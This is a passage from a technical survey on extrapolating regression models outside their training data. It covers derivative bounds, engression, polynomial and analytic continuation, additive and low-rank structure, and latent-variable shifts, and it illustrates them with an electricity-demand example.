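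With slope limits, unlike with stronger assumptions, an error of up to e in the demand determined from the records widens the band by only e on each side, however far the forecast is from the data.

### Derivatives that stay within their observed range

A slope limit that holds between 0 and 30 °C may not hold outside that range. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) explicitly assume that limits of this kind carry over. For a chosen order q, they assume that the q-th derivative in each direction stays, even outside the support, between the smallest and largest values it takes on the support.

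Taylor's theorem then gives bounds. It writes f₀(x) as a polynomial built from the derivatives at a training input x₀, plus a remainder that depends on the q-th derivative at some unknown point between x₀ and x. Replacing that derivative with its observed minimum or maximum gives a lower or upper bound. For an interval of training inputs that ends at b, the bounds at a distance t beyond it are

- for q = 1: f₀(b) + m₁t and f₀(b) + M₁t,
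- for q = 2: f₀(b) + f₀′(b)t + m₂t²/2 and f₀(b) + f₀′(b)t + M₂t²/2,

where m and M are the minimum and maximum of the derivative of that order on the support. Pfister and Bühlmann use whichever x₀ gives the tightest bound. In this case it is the endpoint b, but with gaps or several input dimensions it may be another point.

Suppose demand exceeds its base level by x² megawatts at x °C. Between 0 and 30 °C the slope rises from 0 to 60 MW per degree, so the first-order bounds at 40 °C are 900 and 1,500 MW. The true value, 1,600 MW, is outside these bounds because the slope keeps increasing above 30 °C, which violates the assumption for q = 1. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so both second-order bounds equal the true value.

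But if the air conditioners reach full power just above 30 °C and demand levels off near 900 MW, the records are the same, so the second-order bounds are still both 1,600 MW, about 700 MW too high. The width between the bounds is zero despite this error because it depends on how much the derivative varied in the data, not on how plausible the assumption is.

The bounds are the tightest possible under the assumption. Every function that agrees with f₀ on the support and satisfies the assumption lies between them, and on a closed and bounded domain, such functions come arbitrarily close to either bound. On the support, where the company has data, both bounds equal f₀. Pfister and Bühlmann also show how to estimate the bounds consistently from noisy data without first estimating the support, and they use the gap between the bounds to score how much a prediction relies on extrapolation.

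Second-order bounds depend on the slope at the edge of the data, which makes them more sensitive to errors. Suppose the records determine demand to within e, and the second derivative is at most M in size. The company can estimate the slope at 30 °C by comparing demand there with demand ℓ degrees lower. Errors in the records add up to 2e/ℓ to the error in the slope, and curvature adds up to Mℓ/2. The best choice of ℓ reduces the total to 2√(eM), which is 6.3 MW per degree for e = 5 MW and M = 2. An error of 5 MW in the records can therefore become about 68 MW at 40 °C, not counting uncertainty about the curvature above 30 °C.

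### Monotone functions with noise in the input

Regression models usually add noise to the output, as in Y = g(X) + η. Shen and Meinshausen study what happens when the noise enters earlier:

Y = g(X + η).

For example, let X be the temperature at a weather station and Y the demand in a district whose own temperature differs from the station's by η. On days when the station reads 30 °C, some districts are at 33 °C, and their demand depends on how g behaves above 30 °C. The training labels then contain information about g beyond the support of the training inputs. However, the company doesn't observe η, so it doesn't know which labels came from districts at 33 °C.

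If g is strictly increasing and the noise has median zero, the company can work out values of g outside the support. The median of Y at input x is g(x), so the medians give g on the support. Let h be the 90% quantile of the noise. Because g is increasing, the 90% quantile of Y at x is g(x + h). At an input x well inside the support, the company can find the point where the median curve reaches that value, and the distance from x to that point is h. At the edge of the support, x_max, the 90% quantile of Y is g(x_max + h). Since the company now knows h, this gives it the value of g at a known point outside the support. Repeating the argument for other quantiles gives g up to x_max plus the largest possible noise.

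As an example, suppose g(x) = x²/2 for positive x, the training inputs lie between 0 and 2, and the noise is standard normal. At x = 0.5, the 90% quantile of Y is 1.58. The median curve reaches 1.58 at x = 1.78, so h = 1.78 − 0.5 = 1.28. At x = 2, the 90% quantile of Y is 5.38, so g(2 + 1.28) = g(3.28) = 5.38, although no training input exceeds 2.

Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, uses a neural network g(x, ε) that takes a random number ε as an extra input, so that repeated draws of ε at the same x produce a distribution of labels. Training minimises the average of

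|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|,

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term brings the generated labels close to the observed one, and the second rewards spread among them. Without the second term the network would learn only the median. With both, the average is smallest exactly when the generated distribution matches the true distribution of Y at almost every training input.

Their main theorem assumes that the noise is symmetric and lies between −η_max and η_max, that the training inputs fill the half-line up to x_max, and that g is nonlinear, strictly monotone and twice differentiable. It also allows an added linear term in X. Under these conditions, engression with unlimited data recovers the noise distribution, and recovers g exactly up to x_max + η_max. A larger η_max therefore extends the range over which g is recovered. Unbounded noise in principle determines g everywhere,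 but with normal noise only about one label in 30,000 at the edge of the support comes from a point more than four standard deviations beyond it.

Extrapolating beyond x_max + η_max again requires a slope limit L. At a distance t from the support, the extrapolation uncertainty of the median is Lt for ordinary median regression and, once t exceeds η_max, L(t − η_max) for engression. The improvement for the mean is more gradual, because the mean at any input outside the support already depends on labels from beyond x_max + η_max. If the noise is uniform, the uncertainty of the mean is Lt²/(4η_max) up to t = 2η_max, which at t = η_max is a quarter of the uncertainty of least squares. Fitting only the mean or a single quantile gives none of these gains, even when the model places the noise in the right position, because the information is in how the quantiles relate to each other.

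In simulations with four increasing functions and training inputs no larger than 2, Shen and Meinshausen fitted engression and ordinary network regression 20 times each with the same architecture. The engression medians nearly coincided up to about 4, which would be the theorem's limit if the noise in a finite sample reaches about 2. The regression curves diverged as soon as they left the support.

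They also tested the methods on real data from climate science, biology, public health and other fields. They took 30 pairs of variables, predicted each variable from the other where possible, and split the data at a quantile of the predictor, so that all test inputs lay outside the training range. This gave 590 splits. They chose the networks' settings by cross-validation. The table shows how often each method's squared test error was well above the lowest error of any method on the same split.

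| Method | More than 10% above the lowest error | More than double the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% of splits | 3% |
| Network, median regression | 44% | 9% |
| Network, least squares | 56% | 25% |
| Linear least squares | 54% | 11% |
| Linear quantile regression | 61% | 13% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 28% |

The theory does not fully explain this success. The test used most pairs in both directions, so the noise assumption must fail at least partly in one direction of each of those pairs. Straight-line fits also often came second, which Shen and Meinshausen attribute to real relationships being close to linear outside the training range.

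Engression tends towards a straight line when the noise enters after the function. In the engression paper's analysis of this case, the true function is quadratic and the training inputs take only two values. Least squares can't determine three coefficients from two inputs, so its error at other inputs can be arbitrarily large. Engression converges to the line through the mean labels at the two inputs. For the function x + x² and training inputs 1 and 2, that line is 4x − 2, which gives 18 at x = 5 instead of the true value, 30.

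Noise added to the input of g is scaled by g's slope, so labels spread out more where g is steep. Noise added after g has the same spread everywhere, and a model with noise inside g can reproduce that only if g is a straight line. Engression therefore tends to fit straight lines to such data, and some of its advantage on real data may come from this tendency rather than from information about g beyond the support. When the noise does enter before g, the squared error in the same two-input example falls like n^(−2/3), even far outside the support.

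Users can partly check the assumption about where the noise enters. In the quantile argument, the distance h must be the same at every input where the median curve is available for comparison. If h changes with x, the model is wrong. But the check is impossible at the edge of the support, where extrapolation begins, because the upper quantiles there lie above every value on the known median curve. The company still has to assume that station and district temperatures differ on hot days in the same way as on mild ones.

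### Polynomials

If f₀ is a polynomial of known degree, exact data on an interval determine it everywhere, whether or not it is monotone. If the data have small errors, two different polynomials of degree at most n may both fit them on [−1, 1], so that their difference p stays within e of zero there. The uncertainty in extrapolating to a point x outside the interval then depends on how large p can be at x.

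The worst case is e times the Chebyshev polynomial Tₙ, which stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1] and reaches these two values alternately at n + 1 points. If |p(x)| were larger than eTₙ(x) at some x > 1, there would be a constant c with |c| < 1 such that cp(x) = eTₙ(x). At the n + 1 extreme points, eTₙ is larger in absolute value than cp, so eTₙ − cp is nonzero there and alternates in sign, which gives it n zeros between those points. With the zero at x, it would have n + 1 zeros, too many for a nonzero polynomial of degree n.

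For x > 1, with ζ = x + √(x² − 1),

Tₙ(x) = (ζⁿ + ζ⁻ⁿ)/2.

The largest possible error thus grows exponentially with the degree. At x = 1.5, ζ is 2.618, so a polynomial of degree 10 that stays within e of zero on [−1, 1] can reach about 7,560e.

| Degree | Amplification at x = 1.1 | At x = 1.5 | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 62 | 362 |
| 10 | 42 | 7,560 | 262,000 |
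| 20 | 3,600 | 110 million | 140 billion |

If [−1, 1] stands for 0–30 °C, then 1.5 stands for 37.5 °C, and an error of 1 MW in the records could become an error of 7,560 MW there. Averaging shrinks random errors only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so offsetting this factor would take about 57 million times as much data.

A lower degree reduces the amplification but may leave out part of the true function. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) recommends fitting polynomials by least squares with a degree far below the number of samples. It attributes the bad reputation of polynomial extrapolation to the exponentially growing noise term. The lowest safe degree depends on how quickly polynomials approximate the true function, and therefore on how smooth that function is.

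### Analytic functions

Exact values on an interval also determine an analytic function beyond it, but arbitrarily small errors in those values can produce arbitrarily large errors outside the interval. For any e > 0, the functions eTₙ, where Tₙ is the nth Chebyshev polynomial, are analytic and stay within e of zero on [−1, 1], but at x = 1.5 they grow without limit as n increases.

Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, notes that the problem becomes milder when the function also has a known bound on some region of the complex plane. A suitable region is a Bernstein ellipse, which has its foci at −1 and 1 and extends to (ρ + 1/ρ)/2 on the real axis for some ρ > 1. On the edge of this ellipse, Tₙ has size about ρⁿ/2. If the true function is at most 1 in size inside the ellipse, errors like eTₙ are possible only while eρⁿ/2 is at most about 1, which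 limits n. Putting the largest such n into the formula for Tₙ(x) gives an error of order

e^α, with α = 1 − ln ζ / ln ρ.

Hadamard's three-circles theorem, which limits how fast an analytic function can grow across a ring, shows that no other error does essentially worse. The number of correct digits is therefore multiplied by α. If the ellipse extends to 3, six correct digits on [−1, 1] leave about 2.7 at x = 1.5, 1.5 at x = 2 and none at x = 3. Twelve digits leave twice as many at each point. Since α is below 1, the ratio e^α/e goes to infinity as e goes to zero, so the condition number stays infinite even with the bound.

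The loss of accuracy depends strongly on the shape of the region. In a long strip around the real axis, the number of correct digits falls exponentially with distance, like exp(−πx/2) if the strip extends one unit to either side of the axis. Twelve correct digits fall to roughly 2.5 after one unit and 0.5 after two.

The same problem arises in simulations of quantum systems, where researchers want to invert a Laplace transform that they know only on a real interval. The classical inversion formula needs the transform's values along a vertical line in the complex plane. *Analysis of the Ill-Conditioning of the Discrete Inverse Laplace transform* (2026) explains that noiseless values on the interval determine the values on the line, but that small errors can grow dramatically in the extrapolation.

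For the electricity company, suppose demand rises by 100 MW per degree and levels off around 31 °C along a smooth curve:

demand = 100·[x − ln(1 + exp(5(x − 31)))/5], plus a constant.

This function is analytic on the whole real line, so exact records below 30 °C determine it completely. But it stays within 0.14 MW of a straight line up to 30 °C and is 900 MW below that line at 40 °C, so any realistic measurement error in the records hides the bend. The function has singularities in the complex plane at 31 °C, only 0.63 °C from the real axis, so it is not analytic on any ellipse around the training interval that extends much past 31 °C.

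### Many coordinates of increasing smoothness

Adcock and colleagues extend this theory to functions of infinitely many coordinates, with functions of finitely many coordinates as a special case. In training, each coordinate is uniform on [−1, 1]. The test inputs may have any distribution inside a larger box, in which coordinate i runs from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ.

Their class gives each coordinate its own ellipse in the complex plane. Let aᵢ be the point where the ellipse for coordinate i crosses the positive real axis. For given numbers bᵢ and a total budget ε, the function must be holomorphic (differentiable as a function of complex variables) and at most 1 in size whenever

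Σ bᵢ(aᵢ − 1) ≤ ε.

The larger bᵢ is, the less the ellipse can extend in coordinate i, so a function with a small bᵢ stays analytic far outside [−1, 1] in that coordinate. Adcock and colleagues note that solutions of many differential equations, as functions of the equations' parameters, belong to such classes.

Next comes the condition that ties smoothness to the size of the test box. Write ζᵢ = ωᵢ + √(ωᵢ² − 1), choose a number p between 0 and 1, and let rᵢ = ζᵢ^(2/p − 1). The condition has two parts:

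1. The products bᵢrᵢ shrink fast enough for the sum of their p-th powers to be finite. (Strictly, this must hold for the smallest non-increasing sequence that lies above them.)
2. Σ bᵢ(rᵢ − 1) < ε.

A polynomial term of degree k in coordinate i can grow by a factor of about ζᵢᵏ between the training range and the edge of the test box. The condition makes the function's coefficients shrink faster than these terms grow.

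With m training examples, the largest error anywhere in the test box is then, with high probability, at most of order

(m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p),

plus a term for errors in the labels. For p = 1/2 the error falls almost like 1/m, and for p = 2/3 almost like 1/√m. A smaller p gives a faster rate but makes every rᵢ larger, so the test box has to be smaller.

One of their test functions has 32 coordinates and is a product of terms proportional to 1/(xᵢ + 1 + 2i²). It is holomorphic until the first coordinate reaches −3. If all sides of the test box are equal, the condition allows a rate of 1/m only up to ω = 1.04 and a rate of 1/√m up to 1.08, and it allows no convergence beyond 1.34. An adaptive polynomial method still converged at ω = 1.6 and 1.8, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. When they let the sides grow with i, the method converged even with the 32nd coordinate running from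 −16 to 16.

A bound on the slope makes this last result less surprising. If a function is holomorphic and at most 1 in absolute value within a distance R of a point, its slope at that point is at most 1/R. A coordinate in which the function is very smooth, meaning R is large, therefore has little influence on the function, so going far outside that coordinate's training range changes the function's value little.

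Adcock and colleagues speak of a "blessing of high dimensionality" because extrapolation loses less accuracy relative to ordinary prediction in high dimensions, although adding coordinates doesn't make a given problem easier. With a single coordinate, the error falls exponentially with the degree on the training interval and, more slowly, at test inputs inside the ellipse. But the distribution shift constant, which measures the amplification, can grow exponentially too. Keeping it to about √k for some number k lets the degree grow only like ln k, so the extrapolation error falls only like a power of k. With infinitely many coordinates, even the error on the training distribution falls only like a power of the number of terms. The learner can then choose k polynomial terms, mostly of low degree in each coordinate, whose distribution shift constant is at most √k. For suitable boxes with equal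 sides, extrapolation has the same rate as ordinary prediction, and up to logarithmic factors no method does better in the worst case.

Errors in the labels still limit accuracy. If each label may be off by up to e, the error bound first falls and then rises as the sample grows, because it covers the case where label errors add up instead of averaging out. At its lowest, the bound is of order e^((1/p − 1)/(1/p − 1/2)), which for p = 1/2 is e^(2/3). Label errors of 10^(−6) then allow prediction errors of about 10^(−4).

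The neural network experiments use ordinary architectures. The wing-weight formula has ten inputs and is holomorphic in a box whose half-widths, after rescaling, run from 2.1 to 9, with no limit in the tenth coordinate. Adcock and colleagues tested on boxes that extend a fraction θ of the way from the training cube to the edge of this box, capping the tenth half-width at 10. Even for θ = 0.1, about 96% of test inputs would lie outside the training cube. For every θ they tried, the squared error fell as a power of the number of training examples, at a rate that depended on θ.

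They report the rates for two other formulas. For an electrical circuit, the exponent dropped from 0.40 on the training distribution to 0.19 at ω = 1.3, so halving the error took about 38 times as much data instead of 5.7 times. For a piston, it dropped from 0.44 to 0.21 at ω = 1.4.

In the Navier–Stokes experiment, the input is a function, the initial vorticity (local rotation) of a two-dimensional fluid, and the network predicts how it evolves. The training inputs were smooth random fields and the test inputs were rougher ones. The error again fell steadily, but more slowly for rougher fields. The test inputs lie inside the support of P, because both distributions are Gaussian and have the whole space of input functions as their support. But the two distributions are mutually singular, since fields as rough as the test inputs have probability zero in training. On a computer's finite grid,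 P does dominate Q, but the density ratios are enormous. In a similar experiment on flow through porous material, the network was trained on smooth permeability fields and tested on piecewise constant ones, and the error also fell, though slowly.

The theorem doesn't cover any of these networks. It covers networks that imitate polynomials and whose hidden weights are restricted to a fixed list of values. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that such networks perform no better than the polynomials themselves. The networks' design also depends on the test box, so the learner must know in advance how far the test inputs extend. The polynomial estimator behind the theorem is generally impractical because it requires solving a separate least-squares problem for every candidate set of terms. Adcock and colleagues also call holomorphy a strong assumption that many scientific problems don't satisfy,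 and point out that success on particular functions doesn't establish worst-case rates.

Shen and Meinshausen's least-squares networks scattered widely outside [−2, 2] on a cubic, even though a cubic is holomorphic everywhere. Their labels were noisy, however, and their test inputs extended to more than twice the training range. Adcock and colleagues took their labels from formulas and numerical simulations, and tested the circuit and piston networks at most 40% beyond the training range. Extrapolation can amplify even small label errors many times over, so the difference in noise alone could account for much of the difference in results.

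## Extrapolation from additive, low-rank and compositional structure

A test input can lie outside the support of the training distribution P even though each part of it is common in training. Suppose an electricity company has just started to supply a new city. It has recorded demand on cool weekends (1 GW), warm weekends (3 GW) and cool weekdays (4 GW), but not yet on warm weekdays. Let f(x, y) be demand in GW, with x = 1 for warm days, y = 1 for weekdays, and 0 otherwise. The company knows that f(0,0) = 1, f(1,0) = 3 and f(0,1) = 4, and it needs to predict f(1,1).

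If f is additive, meaning f(x,y) = u(x) + v(y), warm weather adds the same 2 GW on every kind of day, so f(1,1) = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. If f instead has rank one, meaning f(x,y) = a(x)b(y), warm weather triples demand on every kind of day, so f(1,1) = 3 × 4 / 1 = 12. Both functions fit the records perfectly. If the company considers both possible, any forecast of f(1,1) is off by at least 3 GW for one of them.

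Smoothness doesn't help here, because day type has no values between weekend and weekday. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the company is choosing the scale on which the effects of weather and day type add up.

Additivity satisfies the identification condition in this example, and so does rank one as long as f(0,0) is not zero. If demand were zero on weekends in all weather, the records would contain no information about how much warmth multiplies demand, and a rank-one function could take any value at (1,1). Rank one is also more sensitive to errors here. If each record is off by up to 0.1 GW, the additive forecast is off by up to 0.3 GW and the rank-one forecast by up to 2.1 GW.

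### Additive functions

With more categories, an additive function can be learned from few combinations. We can draw a dot for each value of x and each value of y, and join two dots with a line if training contains that combination. The training data determine an additive function at a missing combination exactly when a path of lines connects its two dots. For each line on the path, we can calculate the component at one end from the component at the other and the function's value at that combination. If there is no path, we can take x's dot and every dot connected to it, and add a constant to u and subtract it from v on those dots. This changes the function at the missing combination but at none of the training inputs.

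An additive function of ten inputs with ten values each has only 91 free parameters, even though the inputs have ten billion combinations. Its outputs on a baseline combination and the 90 combinations that differ from it in one input determine the whole function. When two groups of values never occur together in training, connecting them requires a new combination, not more examples of the same ones. If the function may also contain arbitrary interactions between pairs of inputs, every pair of values from different inputs has to occur together in training, because an interaction could be nonzero only on a missing pair.

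Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove that functions of the form Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) can extrapolate to unseen distributions under two conditions. Here xᵢ is a coordinate or a subset of coordinates, and fᵢ can be any function of it. First, the distribution of each xᵢ must be roughly the same in training and test, though their joint distribution may change much more. Second, the covariance of the features must be well-conditioned, meaning that no combination of them is nearly constant in training. To their knowledge, this is the first result that goes beyond both linear models and bounded density ratios, though they call its assumptions stylized.

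A short calculation with the distribution shift constant Δ shows why conditions of this kind work. Suppose there are d coordinates and each has exactly the same distribution under P and Q. The gap between two additive functions is c + Σhᵢ(xᵢ), where c is a constant and each hᵢ has mean zero. Let λ be the largest number for which

E_P[(Σhᵢ)²] ≥ λ Σ E_P[hᵢ²]

for all such functions hᵢ. It is at most 1. Then

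E_Q[(c + Σhᵢ)²] ≤ c² + d Σ E_Q[hᵢ²] = c² + d Σ E_P[hᵢ²] ≤ (d/λ) E_P[(c + Σhᵢ)²].

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the equality holds because each coordinate has the same distribution under P and Q. So Δ² is at most d/λ, however different the joint distributions are. If the distributions of single coordinates differ but their density ratios are at most B, the same argument gives a bound of (d + 1)B/λ.

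For jointly normal training inputs, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. Suppose the training inputs x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.9, so that λ = 0.1 and Δ² is at most 20. In the test, let x₂ = −x₁. Each coordinate has the same distribution as in training, but the test inputs lie on a line that has probability zero under P, so P and Q are singular. The bound is exact here, since the mean square of x₁ − x₂ is 0.2 under P and 4 under Q, a ratio of 20.

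The covariance condition is needed even when each coordinate has the same distribution in training and test. Suppose the company has records only for warm weekends and cool weekdays, and the test contains only cool weekends and warm weekdays, with equal numbers of each type in both sets. Then half the days are warm and half are weekdays in both sets. Let x be 1 on warm days and 0 on cool days, and let y be 1 on weekdays and 0 on weekends. The additive function x + y − 1 is zero on every training day, but 1 on warm weekdays and −1 on cool weekends, so a learner can't distinguish it from the zero function using the training data.

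It is also not enough for the coordinates to be uncorrelated, unless they are jointly normal. If x₁ is uniform on [−1, 1] and x₂ is always |x₁| in training, their correlation is zero, but the additive function |x₁| − x₂ vanishes on all training inputs. This is why the definition of λ ranges over all functions of the coordinates.

Additivity also matters. Dong and Ma point out that even two-layer neural networks have no guarantee outside the support without further assumptions about the shift. A network with a single hidden unit, max(0, x + y − 1), shows this in the two-by-two example. It is 0 at the three observed combinations and 1 at the missing one, so adding any nonzero multiple of it to a network that fits the records changes the prediction at the missing combination without changing the fit.

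### Low-rank functions

With more combinations, the company can test its assumptions to some extent. Suppose it now also has records for hot days and for weekdays on which the city holds a trade fair. Only hot trade-fair days are missing. Demand in GW is:

| | Weekend | Weekday | Weekday with trade fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Warm | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Hot | 6 | 9 | ? |

The four entries at the upper left rule out rank one, because 1 × 6 does not equal 3 × 4. All eight entries are consistent with additivity, which gives 11 for the missing entry.

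A function has rank at most k if it is a sum of k products. Additive functions have rank at most two, since u(x) + v(y) is u(x) times 1 plus 1 times v(y). Let M₁₁ be the two-by-two block at the upper left, M₁₂ the two entries above the missing one, and M₂₁ the two entries to its left. If the whole table has the same rank as M₁₁ and M₁₁ is invertible, the missing entry is

M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ M₁₂,

which generalises 3 × 4 / 1. Here it gives 11 again. The larger class is more sensitive to errors, however. If each entry is off by up to 0.01 GW, the additive forecast from least squares can be off by 0.03 GW, and the rank-two forecast by about 0.16 GW.

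Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, extend this kind of matrix completion to general inputs. They suggest applications such as recognising familiar objects against backgrounds they have never appeared against, or robots that handle new combinations of mass, shape and size. The mean label is an inner product ⟨a(x), b(y)⟩, where the unknown embeddings a and b each turn an input into a possibly infinite list of numbers.

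They divide the values of x and the values of y into two groups each, which makes four blocks of combinations. Training must cover every block with bounded density ratios, except the one in which both x and y come from their second group.

Coverage of three blocks is not enough, because the second groups may have features that the first groups lack. The theory therefore requires, for some constant κ,

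E₂[a(x)a(x)ᵀ] ≤ κ E₁[a(x)a(x)ᵀ],

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the first and second group, and the inequality means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. The same must hold for b. For linear functions, Δ² came from the same comparison of second-moment matrices. Here, though, the learner doesn't know the embeddings and can't compute κ in advance.

The remaining assumption is about rank. Earlier guarantees for tables with entries not missing at random required exactly low rank or a sharp drop in the singular values, but the singular values of real data tend to decline gradually. Simchowitz and colleagues use coordinates in which the second-moment matrix of the embeddings in the first groups is the same for a and b, and they allow its i-th eigenvalue to shrink as slowly as i^(−(1+γ)) for some γ > 0.

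For ordinary least squares with embeddings of length r, cutting off the remaining dimensions adds a term of order r^(6−2γ) to their error bound. This term shrinks as r grows only if γ is above 3. The bound also requires well-conditioned learned embeddings, which they could not guarantee in general.

In one of their examples, the true function is 1 everywhere, but the learner uses embeddings of length two. It may choose a(x) = (1, 0) in the first group and (1, 1) in the second, and the same for b. The inner product is then correctly 1 in the three training blocks but 2 in the missing one. The second dimension doesn't affect the training error because it is always multiplied by zero in those blocks.

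Their remedy has two rounds of training. The learner first fits embeddings that are longer than necessary. Using unlabelled inputs from the block in which both groups are the first, it estimates which dimensions matter there and discards the rest, choosing a cutoff where the eigenvalues drop by a large enough fraction. It then trains shorter embeddings to fit the labels and, on that block, to agree with the reduced predictor. With cutoff r, the squared error on the test distribution is at most of order

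ε² + r^(−2γ),

for every γ > 0, where the sample sizes needed grow polynomially with r, with 1/ε and with the complexity of the class of embeddings. For γ = 1, doubling the cutoff divides the second term by four. In the example, the procedure would discard the second dimension, since it is zero throughout the first groups.

### Using the spread of the labels

We couldn't tell 6 GW from 12 GW using average demand on three kinds of day, but the variation around the average may contain more information. Suppose demand is exp(x ln 3 + y ln 4 + 0.1ε), where ε is a standard normal variable that differs from day to day. On a day with ε = 1, demand is 0.11 GW above the median on cool weekends and 0.32 GW above it on warm ones. If warm weather instead added a fixed 2 GW, demand would be 0.11 GW above the median on both.

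Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, turn this idea into a method called DExtrI. Each training input differs from a baseline in at most one coordinate, while test inputs may differ in all of them. Their model is

Y = Σ fⱼ(Xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ·X + hₖ(ε)),

where the functions fⱼ describe separate effects and the functions gₖ describe interactions. As in engression, the noise enters before a nonlinear function. A single ε drives all the noise, and the interaction part must be strictly increasing in it, so one can compare quantiles across inputs in the same way.

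The identification theorem needs several further conditions:

- The functions fⱼ, gₖ and hₖ are analytic, and each gₖ is a sum of polynomials times exponentials but not itself a polynomial.
- Each hₖ is strictly monotone, is zero at ε = 0 and has no upper or lower limit.
- Each interaction involves at least two coordinates, and no two interactions involve the same set of coordinates.
- No two of the functions hₖ are proportional, and any two that are not proportional grow at different rates for large ε.

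If the training inputs cover an interval on each axis, the distribution of labels at those inputs determines every component, up to constants and rescalings that don't affect predictions. It therefore determines the distribution of labels at every combination of values from those intervals. The result assumes unlimited data, and Šola and colleagues leave finite-sample rates open. Their neural networks do not enforce all the conditions.

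The restriction on where noise may enter is essential. Let x and y now vary between 0 and 1, as a measure of warmth and the share of businesses that are open. Consider the rule

demand = (3ˣ + 4ʸ − 1)·exp(0.1ε).

When y = 0, this is 3ˣ·exp(0.1ε), and when x = 0 it is 4ʸ·exp(0.1ε), so on both axes it has exactly the same distribution as the exponential model above. But at (1,1) its median is 6 GW instead of 12 GW. DExtrI's model excludes it because noise may enter only through terms that involve at least two coordinates. A company whose demand fluctuates by 10% at every level could not learn from these records that the exclusion is wrong.

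Šola and colleagues tested the method on two cancer drug screens. They trained on measurements of single drugs and predicted the survival of cells exposed to combinations. The smaller screen, which they call O'Neil, has 11,856 single-drug measurements of 38 drugs and 358,560 combination measurements. The larger screen, ALMANAC, has about 1.4 million single-drug measurements and 2 million combination measurements. They divided the labels by the standard deviation of the training labels, so an error of 1 equals the variance of the training labels.

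| Method | Squared test error, O'Neil | Squared test error, ALMANAC |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Additive neural network | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Engression | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| Linear regression | 1.76 | 0.87 |

DExtrI clearly did best on the O'Neil screen. On ALMANAC, the purely additive network beat it, as we would expect if most drugs in that screen act roughly independently on the measured scale.

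They also predicted the error rates of small neural networks for all combinations of five training settings, as one might when searching for the best configuration. The training data were 39 runs that varied one setting at a time. DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, 3% to 27% below the additive network, although it nearly tied with engression on one of the seven. On the eighth task it had the highest error of the five methods. Šola and colleagues attribute this to an unusually flat response, which leaves little room for modeling interactions to improve the predictions.

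A third set of tests used six ordinary datasets, including bicycle rentals, house prices and power plant output. The training data included only inputs with at most one coordinate far from its baseline, at three levels of strictness. DExtrI had the lowest average error in all 18 cases, in some by a wide margin. When trained on a quarter of the power plant data, it had a squared error of 0.52, compared with 2.35 for engression, the next best method.

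### Known rules of composition

Additive and rank-one functions are both special cases of f(x,y) = C(u(x), v(y)), where C is a known rule for combining two components. If the training data determine u and v at the values of x and y seen in training, they also determine f at every combination of those values. For example, u(x) and v(y) might be pictures of two objects, and C might paint the first over the second. A learner with this rule built in can draw any pair of objects, including pairs that never appeared together, if it can recover the complete picture of each object from the training images.

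However, each object's picture must be recoverable from the training images. If one object always covers the left half of another in training, no training image shows what that half looks like, even though both objects are in every image. The rule C must also be known, or come from a class small enough for the observed combinations to determine it. If C can be any function, a learner may find the right components and still be free to combine unseen pairs in any way. Learning good representations therefore only moves the choice between 6 GW and 12 GW into the part of the model that combines the representations.

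### Shifts in some latent variables

So far, each part of a test input had to occur in training. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement for parts that don't affect the label. The paper assumes that an input x, such as an image, is an invertible function of two unobserved (latent) variables, x = g(c, s). The variable c determines the label, and its value in a test input must occur in training. The variable s, which may describe the camera angle or the background, can take a value outside its training support. A learner that recovers c from the test input can then predict the label from c as it learned to do in training.

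The hard part is recovering c, because the learner sees only the pixels and may have just one test image. Kong and colleagues first consider dense shifts, in which s can affect every pixel. Here c may take only finitely many values, and each value defines a surface of possible images as s varies. Let D be the smallest distance, at the edge of the training support of s, between the surface of the correct c and any other surface. Let J be the largest factor by which g can magnify a small change in its inputs. The theorem requires s to lie within D/(2J) of its training support. Moving s that far changes the image by at most D/2, so the image remains at least as close to the edge of its own surface as to the edge of any other. For example, if D = 10 and J = 2, s may move up to 2.5 units beyond the training support.

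This is again a slope limit, and it has to hold between the training support and the new value of s, where there are no training images. In their illustration, someone who has seen cats only from the front may recognise one seen from a slight angle but mistake one seen from behind for another animal.

For sparse shifts, in which s affects only a few pixels, the theorem sets no limit on how far s may move. A cow is still recognisable if the background changes from a pasture to the surface of the moon. The pixels that s does not affect must be enough to determine c, which rules out changing the top stroke of a 7 so that it looks like a 1. These pixels must also depend on each other closely enough for the learner to identify them. Formally, for any split of these pixels into two parts, the rank of the derivatives of g for all of them together must be lower than the sum of the ranks for the two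 parts.

Kong and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with two classes, drawing one test input in each of 50 runs. Their method classified 69% to 78% of the test inputs correctly under dense shifts and 70% to 76% under sparse shifts. A model trained only on the original data classified 45% to 59% correctly. The improvement is large, but the accuracy is well short of the exact recovery in the theorems. With only 50 test inputs per setting, each figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, so we can't tell from this experiment whether distance matters less for sparse shifts.

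They also modified an existing method in which an image classifier continues to train on each test image by reconstructing hidden parts of it. Their addition pushes the classifier towards confident predictions, as a stand-in for moving c to a value that was common in training. On ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, this raised average accuracy from 43% to 48%. (These averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each corruption, and don't match the 46% average it reports for the original method.) Accuracy rose for 12 kinds of corruption but fell for defocus, motion and zoom blur, by about ten points for the last two. Since pushing for confidence may help for other reasons, the result is only weak evidence that the classifier recovers c.

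### Interactions that occur only in unseen combinations

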